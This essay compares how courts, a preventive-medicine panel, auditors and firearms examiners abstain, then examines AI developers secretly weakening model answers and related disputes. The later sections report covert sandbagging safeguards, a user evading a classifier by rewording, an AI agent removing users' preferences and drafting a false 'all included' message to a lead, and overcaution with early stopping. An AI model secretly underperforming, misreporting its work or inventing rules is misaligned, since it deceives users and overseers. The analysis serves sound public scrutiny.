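According to *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the United Nations' summary of the case, the judges split seven to seven on this paragraph and the President's casting vote carried it. The paragraph combined the general prohibition with the possible exception, and some of the judges who voted against it believed that every use of nuclear weapons was unlawful. A group can therefore announce that it cannot tell even when several of its members are sure. Meanwhile, states that keep nuclear weapons for the circumstance described in the exception could carry on as before.

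A court may also decline to rule when it knows how it would rule. In *The Passive Virtues* (1961), the Yale law professor Alexander Bickel defended the US Supreme Court for sometimes doing so. A court reviewing a law can strike it down, uphold it, or do neither. In Bickel's view, the public takes a decision to uphold a law as a sign that the law is legitimate. Suppose the justices think a law is unconstitutional, but striking it down would provoke a backlash that might weaken the Court for years. If they have to rule, they may be tempted to bend a constitutional principle to uphold the law, and the bent principle will then govern later cases. If they decline, the law stays in force without their approval, and legislators have time to reconsider it.

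U.S. Supreme Court justices can decline to decide a case in several ways. They can turn down a petition for review, usually without giving reasons. They can also hold that the person suing has too little at stake (lack of standing) or has sued too early (lack of ripeness). An encyclopedia entry, vLex's *Bickel, Alexander M. (1925–1974)*, describes the aim of declining as making room for political democracy while the Court kept enforcing its "principled goals".

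Gerald Gunther, another constitutional scholar, replied in *The Subtle Vices of the "Passive Virtues"* (1964). He accepted that the Court may choose among petitions, since Congress gave it that choice, but argued that standing and ripeness are rules of law about which cases a court must hear. In his view, a court that finds a case unripe because a ruling would be awkward misapplies the law to protect its principles. Gunther summed up Bickel's position as "100 per cent insistence on principle, 20 per cent of the time", which a reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought fair.

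In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), a doctor and his patients challenged Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the state had almost never prosecuted anyone under the ban. But the ban still kept birth-control clinics closed. Later that year police arrested two people who had opened one in New Haven, and in 1965 the Court struck down the ban in their case. Women who depended on the clinics went without them for four more years and had no say in whether the Court's standing was worth that, though Bickel's defenders can say that the Court lost nothing by waiting. Gunther's objection is also strong here because *Poe* was an appeal, and the justices then had a legal duty to decide appeals within their jurisdiction.

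### The "I statement" in preventive medicine

The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of volunteer experts that grades screening tests, counselling and preventive drugs for people without symptoms. When it cannot judge whether a service does more good than harm, it issues an "I statement" (I for insufficient evidence).

| Grade | What the Task Force has concluded | Must most private insurers pay in full? |
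|---|---|---|
| A | High certainty of a substantial net benefit | Yes |
| B | High certainty of a moderate net benefit, or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one | Yes |
| C | At least moderate certainty of a small net benefit | No |
| D | At least moderate certainty of no net benefit, or of net harm | No |
| I | Too little certainty to say | No |

The panel's reasons for low certainty include small or badly designed studies, conflicting results, and gaps in the chain of evidence. For example, there may be good studies showing that a test finds tumours early, but none showing that patients live longer as a result.

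With a D grade, the Task Force recommends against a service and tells doctors to discourage its use. An I statement carries no such advice, so doctors may offer the service, but they should make sure that patients understand the uncertainty. Because doctors must still decide what to do in the meantime, the panel also uses its I statements to discuss how much illness the service might prevent, what harm it might do, what it costs and how widely doctors already use it. This is close to what Jeffrey wanted from scientists, since the panel withholds its verdict but passes on what it knows.

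Later evidence can turn an I statement into a recommendation for or against screening. The Task Force issued an I statement on lung cancer screening in 2004. In 2011 a trial of about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers found roughly 20% fewer lung cancer deaths among those who had low-dose CT scans than among those who had chest X-rays, and in 2013 the panel gave CT screening a B for people at high risk. Blood tests for prostate cancer also had an I statement in 2002, but the panel had changed it to a D by 2012, then raised it to a C in 2018 for men aged 55 to 69. It would therefore have been wrong to read the lung cancer statement as advice against screening or, for some years at least, the prostate cancer statement as mild encouragement.

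Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, most private health plans must cover services graded A or B at no charge to the patient. The Supreme Court left this rule in place in 2025. Plans may cover other services, but the rule does not require them to. In 2023 the Task Force issued an I statement on skin examinations by a clinician to screen for skin cancer. A woman who has a routine mammogram at 50 pays nothing because that service is graded B, but she may get a bill if she also sees a dermatologist to have her skin checked.

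For coverage, then, a finding that the evidence is insufficient has the same effect as a finding that a test does more harm than good. Congress made that choice, not the Task Force. The choice has some merit, because free coverage of every unproven test would raise premiums and expose healthy people to needless treatment. But it leaves the decision about an uncertain test only to patients who can afford it, while the rest go without, as they would if the Task Force had given the test a D.

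### Auditors' disclaimers

An auditor normally gives an opinion on whether a set of accounts is free from material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to matter to readers. The British standard for anything other than a clean opinion is ISA (UK) 705. An auditor who has enough evidence and finds the accounts badly wrong throughout gives an adverse opinion, which resembles the Task Force's D. If the problem affects only part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. The auditor disclaims an opinion, or declines to give one, when evidence is missing and any undetected errors could be both material and pervasive.

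English local government has recently strained this standard severely. Only 1% of councils and other local bodies published their audited accounts for 2022/23 on time, according to *Addressing the local audit backlog* (2024), a government policy paper. The government responded by setting legal deadlines, called backstop dates, for publishing audited accounts. The first, on 13 December 2024, covered every year up to 2022/23, and each later year has its own date. Auditors who ran out of time would have to disclaim an opinion. The government argued that assurance is most valuable for recent accounts, so it was better to give up on the old ones than to let the backlog grow.

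The deadline did not entitle auditors to stop work. The National Audit Office's guidance on those first audits, *LARRIG 02* (2024), allows auditors to conclude that evidence is unobtainable only after "reasonable endeavours" to obtain it. They may not give a backstop that is not yet law as the reason. If a clean or qualified opinion is still possible, they should try to reach one. If it isn't, they should do whatever checks will help the next year's auditor. They must also record why they could not meet the standards and explain the difficulty to the people who govern the council. Their contracts mostly rule out resigning, which auditing standards would otherwise allow.

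The results for each year come from Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), the company that appoints auditors for most of these bodies. Its *Local government audit opinion data* (2024) shows backstop disclaimers on 43.9% of audits for 2022/23. *Local government audit opinion data* (2026) covers the next two years but leaves out pension funds.

| Accounts for | Counted on | Clean | Disclaimed (backstop) | Qualified (backstop) | Not delivered | Total |
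|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 28 February 2025 | 173 | 217 | 8 | 48 | 459 |
| 2023/24 | 27 February 2026 | 177 | 243 | 8 | 18 | 460 |
| 2024/25 | 27 February 2026 | 183 | 188 | 43 | 36 | 457 |

(The totals include a few opinions with extra disclosures or with problems unrelated to the backstop.)

On these figures, backstop disclaimers fell from 243 to 188 in a year. *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions*, by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, calls this an improvement but notes that 36 opinions were still to come. Between the two counts for 2023/24, auditors added 31 late opinions, of which 26 were backstop disclaimers. At that rate, the 36 late opinions would bring the 2024/25 total to nearly 220. Auditors had delivered all but 19 of the 36 by 31 May 2026, according to PSAA's *May 2026 audit opinion data*.

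The disclaimer rate also depends on the denominator. In *Outcomes of the 27 February 2026 local audit backstop*, a statement to Parliament, the local government minister (McGovern, 2026) put disclaimers at about 45%, whereas PSAA's figure is 41%. Most of the gap disappears when PSAA's 188 disclaimers are divided by the 421 opinions that auditors had delivered.

McGovern reported that few bodies received a disclaimer for the first time in 2026, so most of the disclaimers were repeats. One disclaimer tends to lead to another because each year's accounts build on the previous year's. Suppose a council reports reserves of £42 million, with £40 million brought forward and £2 million added this year. An auditor can check every pound of the £2 million and still have no assurance about the total if nobody audited the £40 million. A qualified opinion often marks a partial recovery, where the auditor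 can vouch for most of the accounts but not for some balances carried forward.

The recovery has been slower than the government planned. In 2024 it hoped to end most backstop disclaimers with the 2024/25 accounts. A year later, the housing and local government ministry (MHCLG) said in its *Ministerial letter to local bodies* that it aimed to clear them all by the end of 2027/28. Lepper (2026), in *Survey reveals audit still struggling*, reports that PSAA's chair, Bill Butler, told MPs in June that local audit had left "intensive care" but was still in "high dependency".

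When an auditor disclaims an opinion on a council's accounts, the council still publishes them, but no auditor has vouched for the figures. Residents and councillors lose a check on public money. Lenders may also worry, although the government has asked them to consider the exceptional circumstances and says the councils should not be "unfairly judged". In June 2026 the National Audit Office also disclaimed its opinion on the accounts of the whole UK public sector, for the third year running, because it lacked assurance about so much of the English local data.

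Councils are also being charged for the disclaimers. PSAA's *Consultation outcome on Firms’ Project Cost Fee Variations* (2026) sets out how audit firms will recover the £4.5 million they spent on methods and training for the backlog. Each body that received a disclaimed or qualified opinion because of the backstop pays an extra 7% of its standard audit fee, which the ministry has promised to reflect in later grants. Many councils told PSAA that they had prepared their accounts on time and joined the backlog only because auditors were short of staff.

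It therefore matters who appears to be at fault for a disclaimer. Auditors must distinguish disclaimers caused by the backstop from those caused by weaknesses in a council's own records. If a council's managers missed the deadline without good reason, the auditor may decide that they, not the backstop, limited the audit. The distinction also affects funding, since £49 million from the ministry covers only the backstop cases, according to PSAA's *If a body has received a modified audit opinion for a reason*. But a disclaimer can also be attributed to the backstop when the audit came too late because the firm had nobody to send. In such a case, the statement that the auditor lacked time is true but doesn't explain why.

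### Inconclusive findings in forensic science

When a gun fires, it leaves marks on the ejected metal cartridge case. A firearms examiner compares a case from a crime scene with cases fired from a suspect's gun. Under the rules of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, the main possible findings are identification (the same gun), elimination (a different gun) and inconclusive. Examiners call a comparison inconclusive if the marks agree somewhat but not enough to identify the gun, if they differ somewhat but not enough to eliminate it, or if there are too few useful marks to point either way. If a report gives only the word "inconclusive", lawyers have to guess which of these the examiner meant.

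How researchers score these findings when they test examiners can change the error rate enormously. In *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014) gave 218 examiners 15 comparisons each, five of cartridge cases from the same gun and ten of cases from different guns.

| Truth | Identification | Elimination | Inconclusive | Total |
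|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 4 | 11 | 1,090 |
| Different guns | 22 | 1,421 | 735 | 2,178 |

For different guns, the mistake is an identification, which could help to convict an innocent person. There were 22 of these.

| Inconclusive findings count as | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 / 2,178 = 1.0% | 4 / 1,090 = 0.4% |
| Neither (left out) | 22 / 1,443 = 1.5% | 4 / 1,079 = 0.4% |
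| Errors | 757 / 2,178 = 34.8% | 15 / 1,090 = 1.4% |

Baldwin and colleagues counted inconclusive findings in the total but not as errors, which gives an error rate of 1.0%. Their defenders argue that an examiner who reports "inconclusive" has made no false statement about the gun. In a 2016 report on forensic evidence, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology excluded the inconclusive findings and arrived at 1.5%, or one error in 66. It reasoned that a jury hearing about an identification needs to know how often examiners are wrong when they reach a conclusion.

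Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of Scientific Measurements in Forensic Science*, argue that an inconclusive finding can be a mistake. If the marks are good enough to show that two cartridge cases came from different guns, an examiner who calls the comparison inconclusive has made an error. If the marks are too poor to show this, "inconclusive" is the right response, and a confident elimination would be a guess, even if it was correct. Scoring an inconclusive finding therefore requires knowing how much the marks could show as well as which gun fired them, but most studies record only which gun it was.

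None of the three scoring rules gives examiners the right incentive. If inconclusive findings count as correct, an examiner can get a perfect score by deciding nothing. Leaving them out rewards an examiner who answers only the easiest comparisons. If they count as errors, an honest "can't tell" scores as badly as a false identification, so a guess is always worth making. Kalai and colleagues found the same fault in tests of language models.

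Reporting coverage alongside selective risk avoids most of this. When the guns were different, the examiners reached a conclusion in 66% of comparisons and were wrong in 1.5% of those. When the gun was the same, they reached a conclusion in 99% of comparisons and were wrong in 0.4% of those. A court can see from these four figures that the examiners rarely made a false identification but failed to rule out the wrong gun about a third of the time.

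Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science* that an inconclusive finding is neither correct nor incorrect, but can be appropriate or inappropriate depending on whether the examiner followed the method. The method itself needs a separate assessment, because examiners could all follow it and still be unable to tell many guns apart.

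The gap between 1% and 34% makes an inconclusive finding evidence that the guns were different. Examiners in this study gave one 33 times as often when the guns were different as when they were the same. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, an inconclusive finding would leave a 97% chance that the guns were different. A defendant whose gun produced that result would have fairly strong evidence in his favour, but a jury might hear only that the examiner couldn't rule his gun out. The ratio may be much lower in real cases, where damaged evidence can make either kind of comparison hard. The cartridge cases in this study were in good condition, and the examiners were volunteers who knew they were taking part in a study.

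Some of the imbalance probably comes from laboratory policy. Some laboratories do not let examiners eliminate a gun on fine marks alone when its general features, such as calibre and firing pin shape, match. An examiner there who is convinced that the guns differ may still have to write "inconclusive", so a refusal required by policy looks like uncertainty.

### Abstaining to avoid blame

The four practices compare as follows. The Supreme Court has its own row because its rules are nearly the reverse of the French ones.

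| Who abstains | What permits it | What they must state | Default outcome | Who carries it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French judge | Nothing, if the only ground is a gap in the law | A ruling, with reasons | The burden of proof decides | Whoever had to prove the point |
| US Supreme Court | Lack of standing or ripeness, or its choice among petitions | Grounds for a dismissal, usually none for refusing a petition | The law or the lower court's ruling stands | People whom that law or ruling burdens |
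| Task Force | Too little certainty about net benefit | What evidence is missing, and what doctors might consider | No guarantee of free coverage | Patients, above all poorer ones |
| Auditor | Missing evidence that could hide material and pervasive errors | The basis for the disclaimer | Accounts appear without assurance | Residents, lenders and the next auditor |
| Firearms examiner | Marks too weak to identify or eliminate | The finding, often without its cause | The case goes on without the comparison | Whichever side a conclusion would have helped |

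The Task Force's rules for abstaining are perhaps the most defensible. It reviews the evidence before it abstains, names what is missing, and can point to cases such as lung cancer screening where new evidence changed the grade. The auditors' guidance has similar strengths because it requires reasonable endeavours and work that helps the next auditor. French law is equally useful in a different way, because it settles in advance who loses if the doubt remains. The consequences of an inconclusive finding, by contrast, depend largely on how the lawyers interpret it.

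Even under good rules, an institution can abstain to protect itself. Mistaken decisions tend to be easier to trace than mistaken abstentions. If an examiner identifies the wrong gun, DNA evidence may expose the error years later, but nobody reopens a case to check whether an inconclusive comparison should have cleared the defendant. An auditor who signs off the accounts of a council that then goes bankrupt can expect an inquiry. Had the auditor disclaimed an opinion, they could defend themselves by pointing to the reasons in the report. An expert who cares mainly about reputation will therefore abstain more often than the people affected would want, perhaps without realising it.

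The risk is greatest where the official ground for abstaining is true, or at least arguable, but isn't the real reason. An institution can say "unripe" when it means "too controversial", "the backstop" when it means "we had no staff", or "inconclusive" when it means "our laboratory forbids eliminations". McGrath's politician, who suspends judgment on climate change to keep his donors happy, does much the same when he says he is waiting for more evidence. The Task Force is less exposed to this risk once it takes up a topic, because outsiders can read the studies and disagree with the grade. But it also chooses its topics, and a service it never reviews gets no I statement and no account of what evidence is missing.

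One partial remedy is to make excessive caution as visible as error. A laboratory could secretly include comparisons with known answers in examiners' ordinary work and record how often each examiner abstains on marks that a panel of colleagues has found clear enough to decide. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" on most of these would look careful under the scoring that Baldwin and colleagues used, but would now have to explain the abstentions. It is harder to see how anyone could do this for a supreme court, which hears each case only once and has no higher court to review whether the case was really unripe.

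## What changes when a system withholds without saying so?

When a court dismisses a case as unripe or an auditor disclaims an opinion, the people concerned at least know they have no ruling or opinion, even if the stated reason isn't the real one. For about two days in June 2026, Anthropic had an AI model give weaker answers to certain requests without telling the people who made them, so some users may not have known that anything was being withheld.

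### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of the same underlying model. Mythos went to a small number of vetted partners, while Fable went on general release with extra classifiers that check for requests on dangerous subjects.

Fable had a labelled fallback from the start for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train another). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user saw a notice. In its launch post, quoted by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

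Anthropic handled requests for help with frontier language-model development differently. These included building pretraining pipelines (the software for a model's first and largest stage of training), spreading training across many machines, and designing specialised chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the original passage from the system card. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards for these requests "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would answer less effectively itself rather than fall back to another model.

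The passage lists three methods for doing this. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights rather than the whole model. Anthropic gave no figure for how much weaker the answers would be. In another part of the passage, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it expected little effect on the model's behaviour beyond limiting its usefulness for frontier development.

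Weakening the model without side effects was apparently hard. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, though the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations depends on their share of all traffic, which Anthropic didn't publish. If they produced 1% of it, roughly 3% of their requests would get weakened answers, but if they produced only 0.1%, about 30% would.

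Anthropic had therefore disclosed the policy, on page 13 of a 319-page document, but ruled out telling users when it affected a particular answer. A chip designer who read the card would know that Fable might weaken some answers about chips, but not whether it had weakened the answers she received.

Several news reports confused the hidden safeguards with the visible ones. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* and Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* both describe Fable as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* distinguishes the two correctly. The difference matters because a rerouted request still gets the second model's best answer. Under the hidden safeguards, a user might have done better by choosing Opus 4.8,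 at half the price.

### The objections and the reversal

Researchers found the passage within hours, and some objected mainly to the secrecy. Lambert, who works on open models, told his readers he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier as it had for other subjects. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". According to Goldman, Ball thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

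Others objected to the restriction itself, and a notice would not answer their objections. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its lead. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said the limits would hold back medical research that depends on AI.

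Anthropic agreed to disclose the restriction but kept it in place. On 10 June it told reporters that it would make the safeguards visible and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". The changelog in its revised card, dated 11 June, records changes to both the safeguards and their description. A flagged request would now fall back to an Opus model, as requests on the other subjects did. What users are told depends on how they access Fable.

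| Where the request comes from | What happens if the classifier flags it | What shows this |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop or mobile app | The latest Opus model answers | A notice naming the model |
| Developer's own software, default setting | Anthropic blocks the request | A refusal with a category of reason |
| Developer's own software, with fallback switched on | A designated second model answers | A record in the data returned to the software |
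| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and the user can't change this | An event in the session data |

In the last two rows, the information goes to software. A company that builds a tutoring app on Fable could receive the record and never show it to the student. The abstention would then be covert to the student, even though Anthropic disclosed it to the company.

Lambert added a note to his article on 11 June saying that the change met a key concern but did not fully repair the broken trust. The blogger Simon Willison also welcomed the change, but in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), he said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether.

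### Why a developer might want secrecy

When Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the safeguards, it explained why it had hidden them. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be made robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed the company to launch quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that the filter blocks). The company warned that making the safeguards visible would cause more false positives until it improved the classifiers.

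The argument that notices help people evade a classifier is a serious one. Suppose a rival laboratory wants help that the classifier should block, and each rewording of its request has a 5% chance of getting past. After 20 attempts, it has a 64% chance of at least one success. If every blocked request produces a notice, the laboratory can stop at the first answer without one. If there are no notices, it has 20 answers, with an average of one at full strength, and has to work out which, if any, are at full strength.

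The company has to block more wordings, and therefore more harmless requests, to stop someone who can see the notices. thezvi quotes a user who claimed, perhaps jokingly, that Fable would help with his research as long as he kept saying it was for safety and never used the word "improve". Someone with worse intentions could learn to do the same.

Anthropic also had reason to doubt that its usual remedies would work. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms. Its revised card cites the risk of speeding up developers whose systems could be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. The company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it also worried that foreign adversaries might use Claude to improve their chips. Banning an account does little to stop an adversary who can open another.

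But secrecy works best against people who can't test the answers. Much of this work has measurable results, such as how fast training code runs. A well-funded rival could run all 20 versions and keep the best one, especially after reading in the system card that some answers might be weak. Testing them would take time and computing power, so secrecy would still slow the rival down. A graduate student with one machine and a deadline is more likely to use the weakened code.

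Anthropic may well have been right that there were few false positives, but that claim is also hard to check, because users can't report a mistaken block they don't know about. When the company introduced the visible version, it asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, and said the reports would help it tune the classifiers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an obvious mistake that a notice exposed. The day after launch, the biology filter sent the question "What is protein?" to the weaker model. A day later, Fable answered normally.

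### What the person loses

Like Grice's mechanic, someone who gets a poor answer without being told that the system held back has no reason to look for help elsewhere. They may conclude that the problem is hard or that the approach doesn't work. The loss can continue long after the conversation if an engineer abandons a good design because Fable's version of it performed badly.

Hidden weakening can also spoil experiments. Understanding AI reports that critics worried it would stop academics from measuring what the model could do. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3%. Because the safeguards were visible, Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable's attempts had triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8, a likely reason for its lower score. If a hidden safeguard had weakened those attempts instead, an outside tester would have seen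 only the lower score and might have blamed the model's coding ability.

The same problem affects experiments that use Claude only as a tool. A researcher might ask Fable to implement two methods for training a language model and compare the results. If the classifier flags only one of the requests, that method will probably do worse for reasons unrelated to its merits, and the researcher may publish a false conclusion. Repeating the experiment with Fable could reproduce the error.

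Secrecy also gives users a reason to suspect every poor answer. Suppose Fable gives poor answers to 10% of ordinary requests in some field and to all requests where it secretly weakens its answer. If it weakens 0.03% of answers, the chance that a given poor answer was deliberately weakened is only 0.3%. At an organisation where it weakens 3%, the chance rises to 24%. Users can't tell which figure applies, because nobody has told their organisation whether it is among the affected 0.1%. If users trusted Fable to notify them whenever it weakened an answer, they would know that a poor answer without a notice was an ordinary failure.

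Users had begun to suspect Anthropic of weakening its models before the June policy. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported in April that people were sharing examples of worse output and speculating that the company had deliberately scaled Claude back to save money or free up computing power. The policy made similar suspicions harder to dismiss, though it did not show that the earlier ones were right.

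thezvi accepts Anthropic's account of its motives and still thinks the choice was a bad one. His argument is that a tenfold increase in blocked requests would be less disruptive if the blocks were visible, because the user would at worst get an answer from Opus 4.8, which is a good model. Weakening 0.03% of requests in secret would be worse if it made people worry about 3% of them. These are his illustrative figures, and nobody measured how many people worried. But they identify a cost that Anthropic's comparison left out. The company was counting false positives, while secrecy also harms people whose requests the filter never touches.

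### OpenAI's two routing systems

OpenAI had already faced a milder version of this problem. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Later that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many of them liked for its warmth, noticed that a different model was answering their emotional messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained on X that the company was testing a safety router that switched models one message at a time. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

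In February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. Requests that its systems flagged as possible hacking were sent to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI warned in its documentation that this could happen to people doing legitimate security work, who could regain the newer model by joining a programme for trusted users. At first the Codex software did not show users when it had switched models. OpenAI then added a message about the switch to a test version of its command-line tool and said that other versions would follow.

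| Case | What answers a flagged request | Notice at first | Notice later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, emotional messages | A model that OpenAI considers better suited | None | If the user asks |
| Codex, suspected hacking | An older model | None in the software | A message in the software |
| Fable 5, frontier development | At first Fable itself, weakened; later an Opus model | None, by design | A notice or a stated refusal |

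The ChatGPT case is the hardest to classify. OpenAI thought the second model would give a distressed person better help, so it wasn't withholding help as such. But a subscriber who had paid to talk to GPT-4o might reasonably believe that GPT-4o was answering. An explanation available on request also does little for people who have no reason to ask.

In both OpenAI cases, the missing notice looks more like a product flaw than part of the safeguard, and OpenAI could fix it without changing how the routing worked. Anthropic's safeguard depended on users not knowing when it was active, so Anthropic had to replace it.

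### The developers' own rules

Claude's constitution bans sandbagging, so Claude itself may not secretly weaken an answer as the hidden safeguards did. Claude should also by default tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere, even if a business that builds products on Claude instructs otherwise. Anthropic had thus barred these businesses from using Claude to secretly withhold help before it did so itself through the hidden safeguards.

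Anthropic could reply that these rules govern Claude's choices, and that Claude made no choice here. The company changed the prompt or the model's internal state, and the weakened model may then have answered as well as it could. That might clear the model of dishonesty, but it doesn't clear the company, because the user still has the same false belief and Anthropic intended the safeguards to be invisible.

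OpenAI's *Model Spec* counts it as lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. It does let the model keep some instructions confidential. A user who learned that an answer was deliberately weak would understand it differently. Under this rule, a model could keep the details of a filter confidential and still say that it wasn't giving full help.

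Rules against covert underperformance also help developers detect dangerous behaviour. In the same system card, Anthropic considers the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies of its own accord. A company checking for this would look for unexplained poor work on its training systems. The hidden safeguards were meant to produce the same poor work, so the company couldn't have told a misbehaving model from one doing what Anthropic had arranged.

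### Can publishing the policy ever be enough?

Tax authorities keep secrets for a reason much like Anthropic's. The US Internal Revenue Service uses a secret formula to help pick tax returns for audit, and federal law lets it withhold its selection standards if publishing them would seriously impair enforcement. If people knew exactly what triggered an audit, some would arrange their returns to avoid one. Few people think this makes the system illegitimate, so it seems an authority may publish a general policy without disclosing how it applies the policy.

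The tax authority hides its standards, but it tells the people it audits, usually by letter, and they can answer its questions and appeal. A taxpayer doesn't know that a formula has flagged her return until the letter arrives, but she loses nothing by not knowing sooner. With Fable, the user was to bear the loss and never be told. The tax example therefore supports keeping a classifier's details secret much more than it supports hiding the classifier's decisions from the people they affect.

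Anthropic has one good answer to this comparison. Most taxpayers file once a year, so they can learn little about the formula by trial and error, whereas a chatbot user can send thousands of rewordings in a day. The company might reduce that problem by waiting a week before telling users which answers it had weakened. Probing would then be slow, and researchers could still correct their experiments before publishing. But users could unknowingly rely on weakened answers during that week, so the delay would suit research better than urgent work.

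Drug trials come closer to what Anthropic did, because researchers disclose the policy but hide each instance. A volunteer in a placebo-controlled trial knows that some participants will get an inactive pill, but not whether she is one of them. This is acceptable because she agrees to it beforehand after a clear explanation, an ethics committee has reviewed the plan, doctors can find out in an emergency what she took, and the secrecy usually ends with the trial. Publishing a paragraph on page 13 of a technical document does not obtain that kind of consent. Fable's users also had no independent reviewer and no date on which they would find out whether they had been affected.

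If a developer limits a model during training, publishing a policy may be all it can do. The Russian news article *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic changed the training of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to hold back some abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems. Anthropic said the change should not interfere with ordinary programming or conventional machine-learning research.

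A developer can't notify users each time such a model's limits affect an answer, because no filter switches on when they ask for help. The model may be giving the best answer it can. thezvi points out that every AI company's training inhibits some kinds of output in ways users can't see, and that the companies don't always understand what they have inhibited. Such a limit is less deceptive than the June safeguards if the developer describes it clearly, since outsiders can measure it in the model that everyone uses and customers can choose another product. But a vague description may leave them unsure whether a particular failure comes from the limit, a mistake or something the developer hasn't disclosed.

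### The sabotage claims of November 2026

That uncertainty fed a public dispute later in the month. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) traces it to a post on X on 24 November, after which more users claimed that Claude was deliberately damaging their machine-learning projects. A developer known as Astropulse compared two image models, one he had built with Claude's help and one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. He said the Gemini version was doing better after 4,000 training steps than the Claude version after 24,000.

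Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, replied on X that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. KIberblick noted on 28 November that there was no formal company statement, though Arbus wrote as "we". Arbus blamed overcaution, saying Claude gets too attached to rules it made up during a long task. He also confirmed the hidden safeguards of June and called them a mistake. The next day, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reported that the complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research.

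The evidence on particular projects is mixed. Freedom Bunker (2026), which reposted an article from the website ZeroHedge, gives the most detail. Arbus said that Astropulse's comparison was unfair because the Gemini session had started from Claude's work. Astropulse agreed to collect material for Anthropic to examine.

Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper, published logs of a different problem. An engineer had told Claude to test every preference members expressed about looks, including skin tone. Some of the AI agents working under Claude labelled skin tone a protected trait, and one of them later removed those preferences from the code. Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

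Crémieux, whom Kozloski had invited to check the logs, disputed that Claude had done this silently. Claude had told the engineer that the fix dropped those preferences and had noted it in the summary for reviewers. But according to the logs, Claude also drafted a message to the project's lead saying that every preference was included. If that account is right, Claude disclosed the change to the engineer but gave the lead a false picture of the product, even if no one intended sabotage.

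Some of the supposed proof is weak. Kozloski had asked Gemini a leading question, whether Claude had sabotaged his code. Other users questioned Claude until it confessed. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that Drew Breunig, the founder of a software company, warned that such confessions prove nothing because a chatbot nearly always apologises, even when it made the right choice. He also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI, and cited the new limits on Fable 5.2.

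Anthropic's own tests show that Claude sometimes stops too early. According to the Russian article, the system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that the model ended 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open-ended research without running an experiment. In repeated coding tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Changing the instructions and surrounding software could reduce early stops.

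These figures make the complaints about unfinished work more believable, but they don't show a motive. Overcaution should appear in many kinds of work. Arbus said it did, including at Anthropic and in Opus 5.5, which did not have the new training limits. Deliberate interference with rivals should instead be concentrated in tasks that would help build competing models. Keeper's complaint about dating preferences fits overcaution better, while Astropulse's could fit either explanation.

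The original Fable 5 card made the argument worse. It was still on Anthropic's website in November with no note that the company had replaced it, according to Freedom Bunker, and people were sharing screenshots of its paragraph on hidden safeguards as if it described current policy. Arbus asked users with complaints to send their session IDs so that Anthropic could investigate. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent critic of AI restrictions, asked for third-party tests instead, because he found the company hard to trust after its actions in June.

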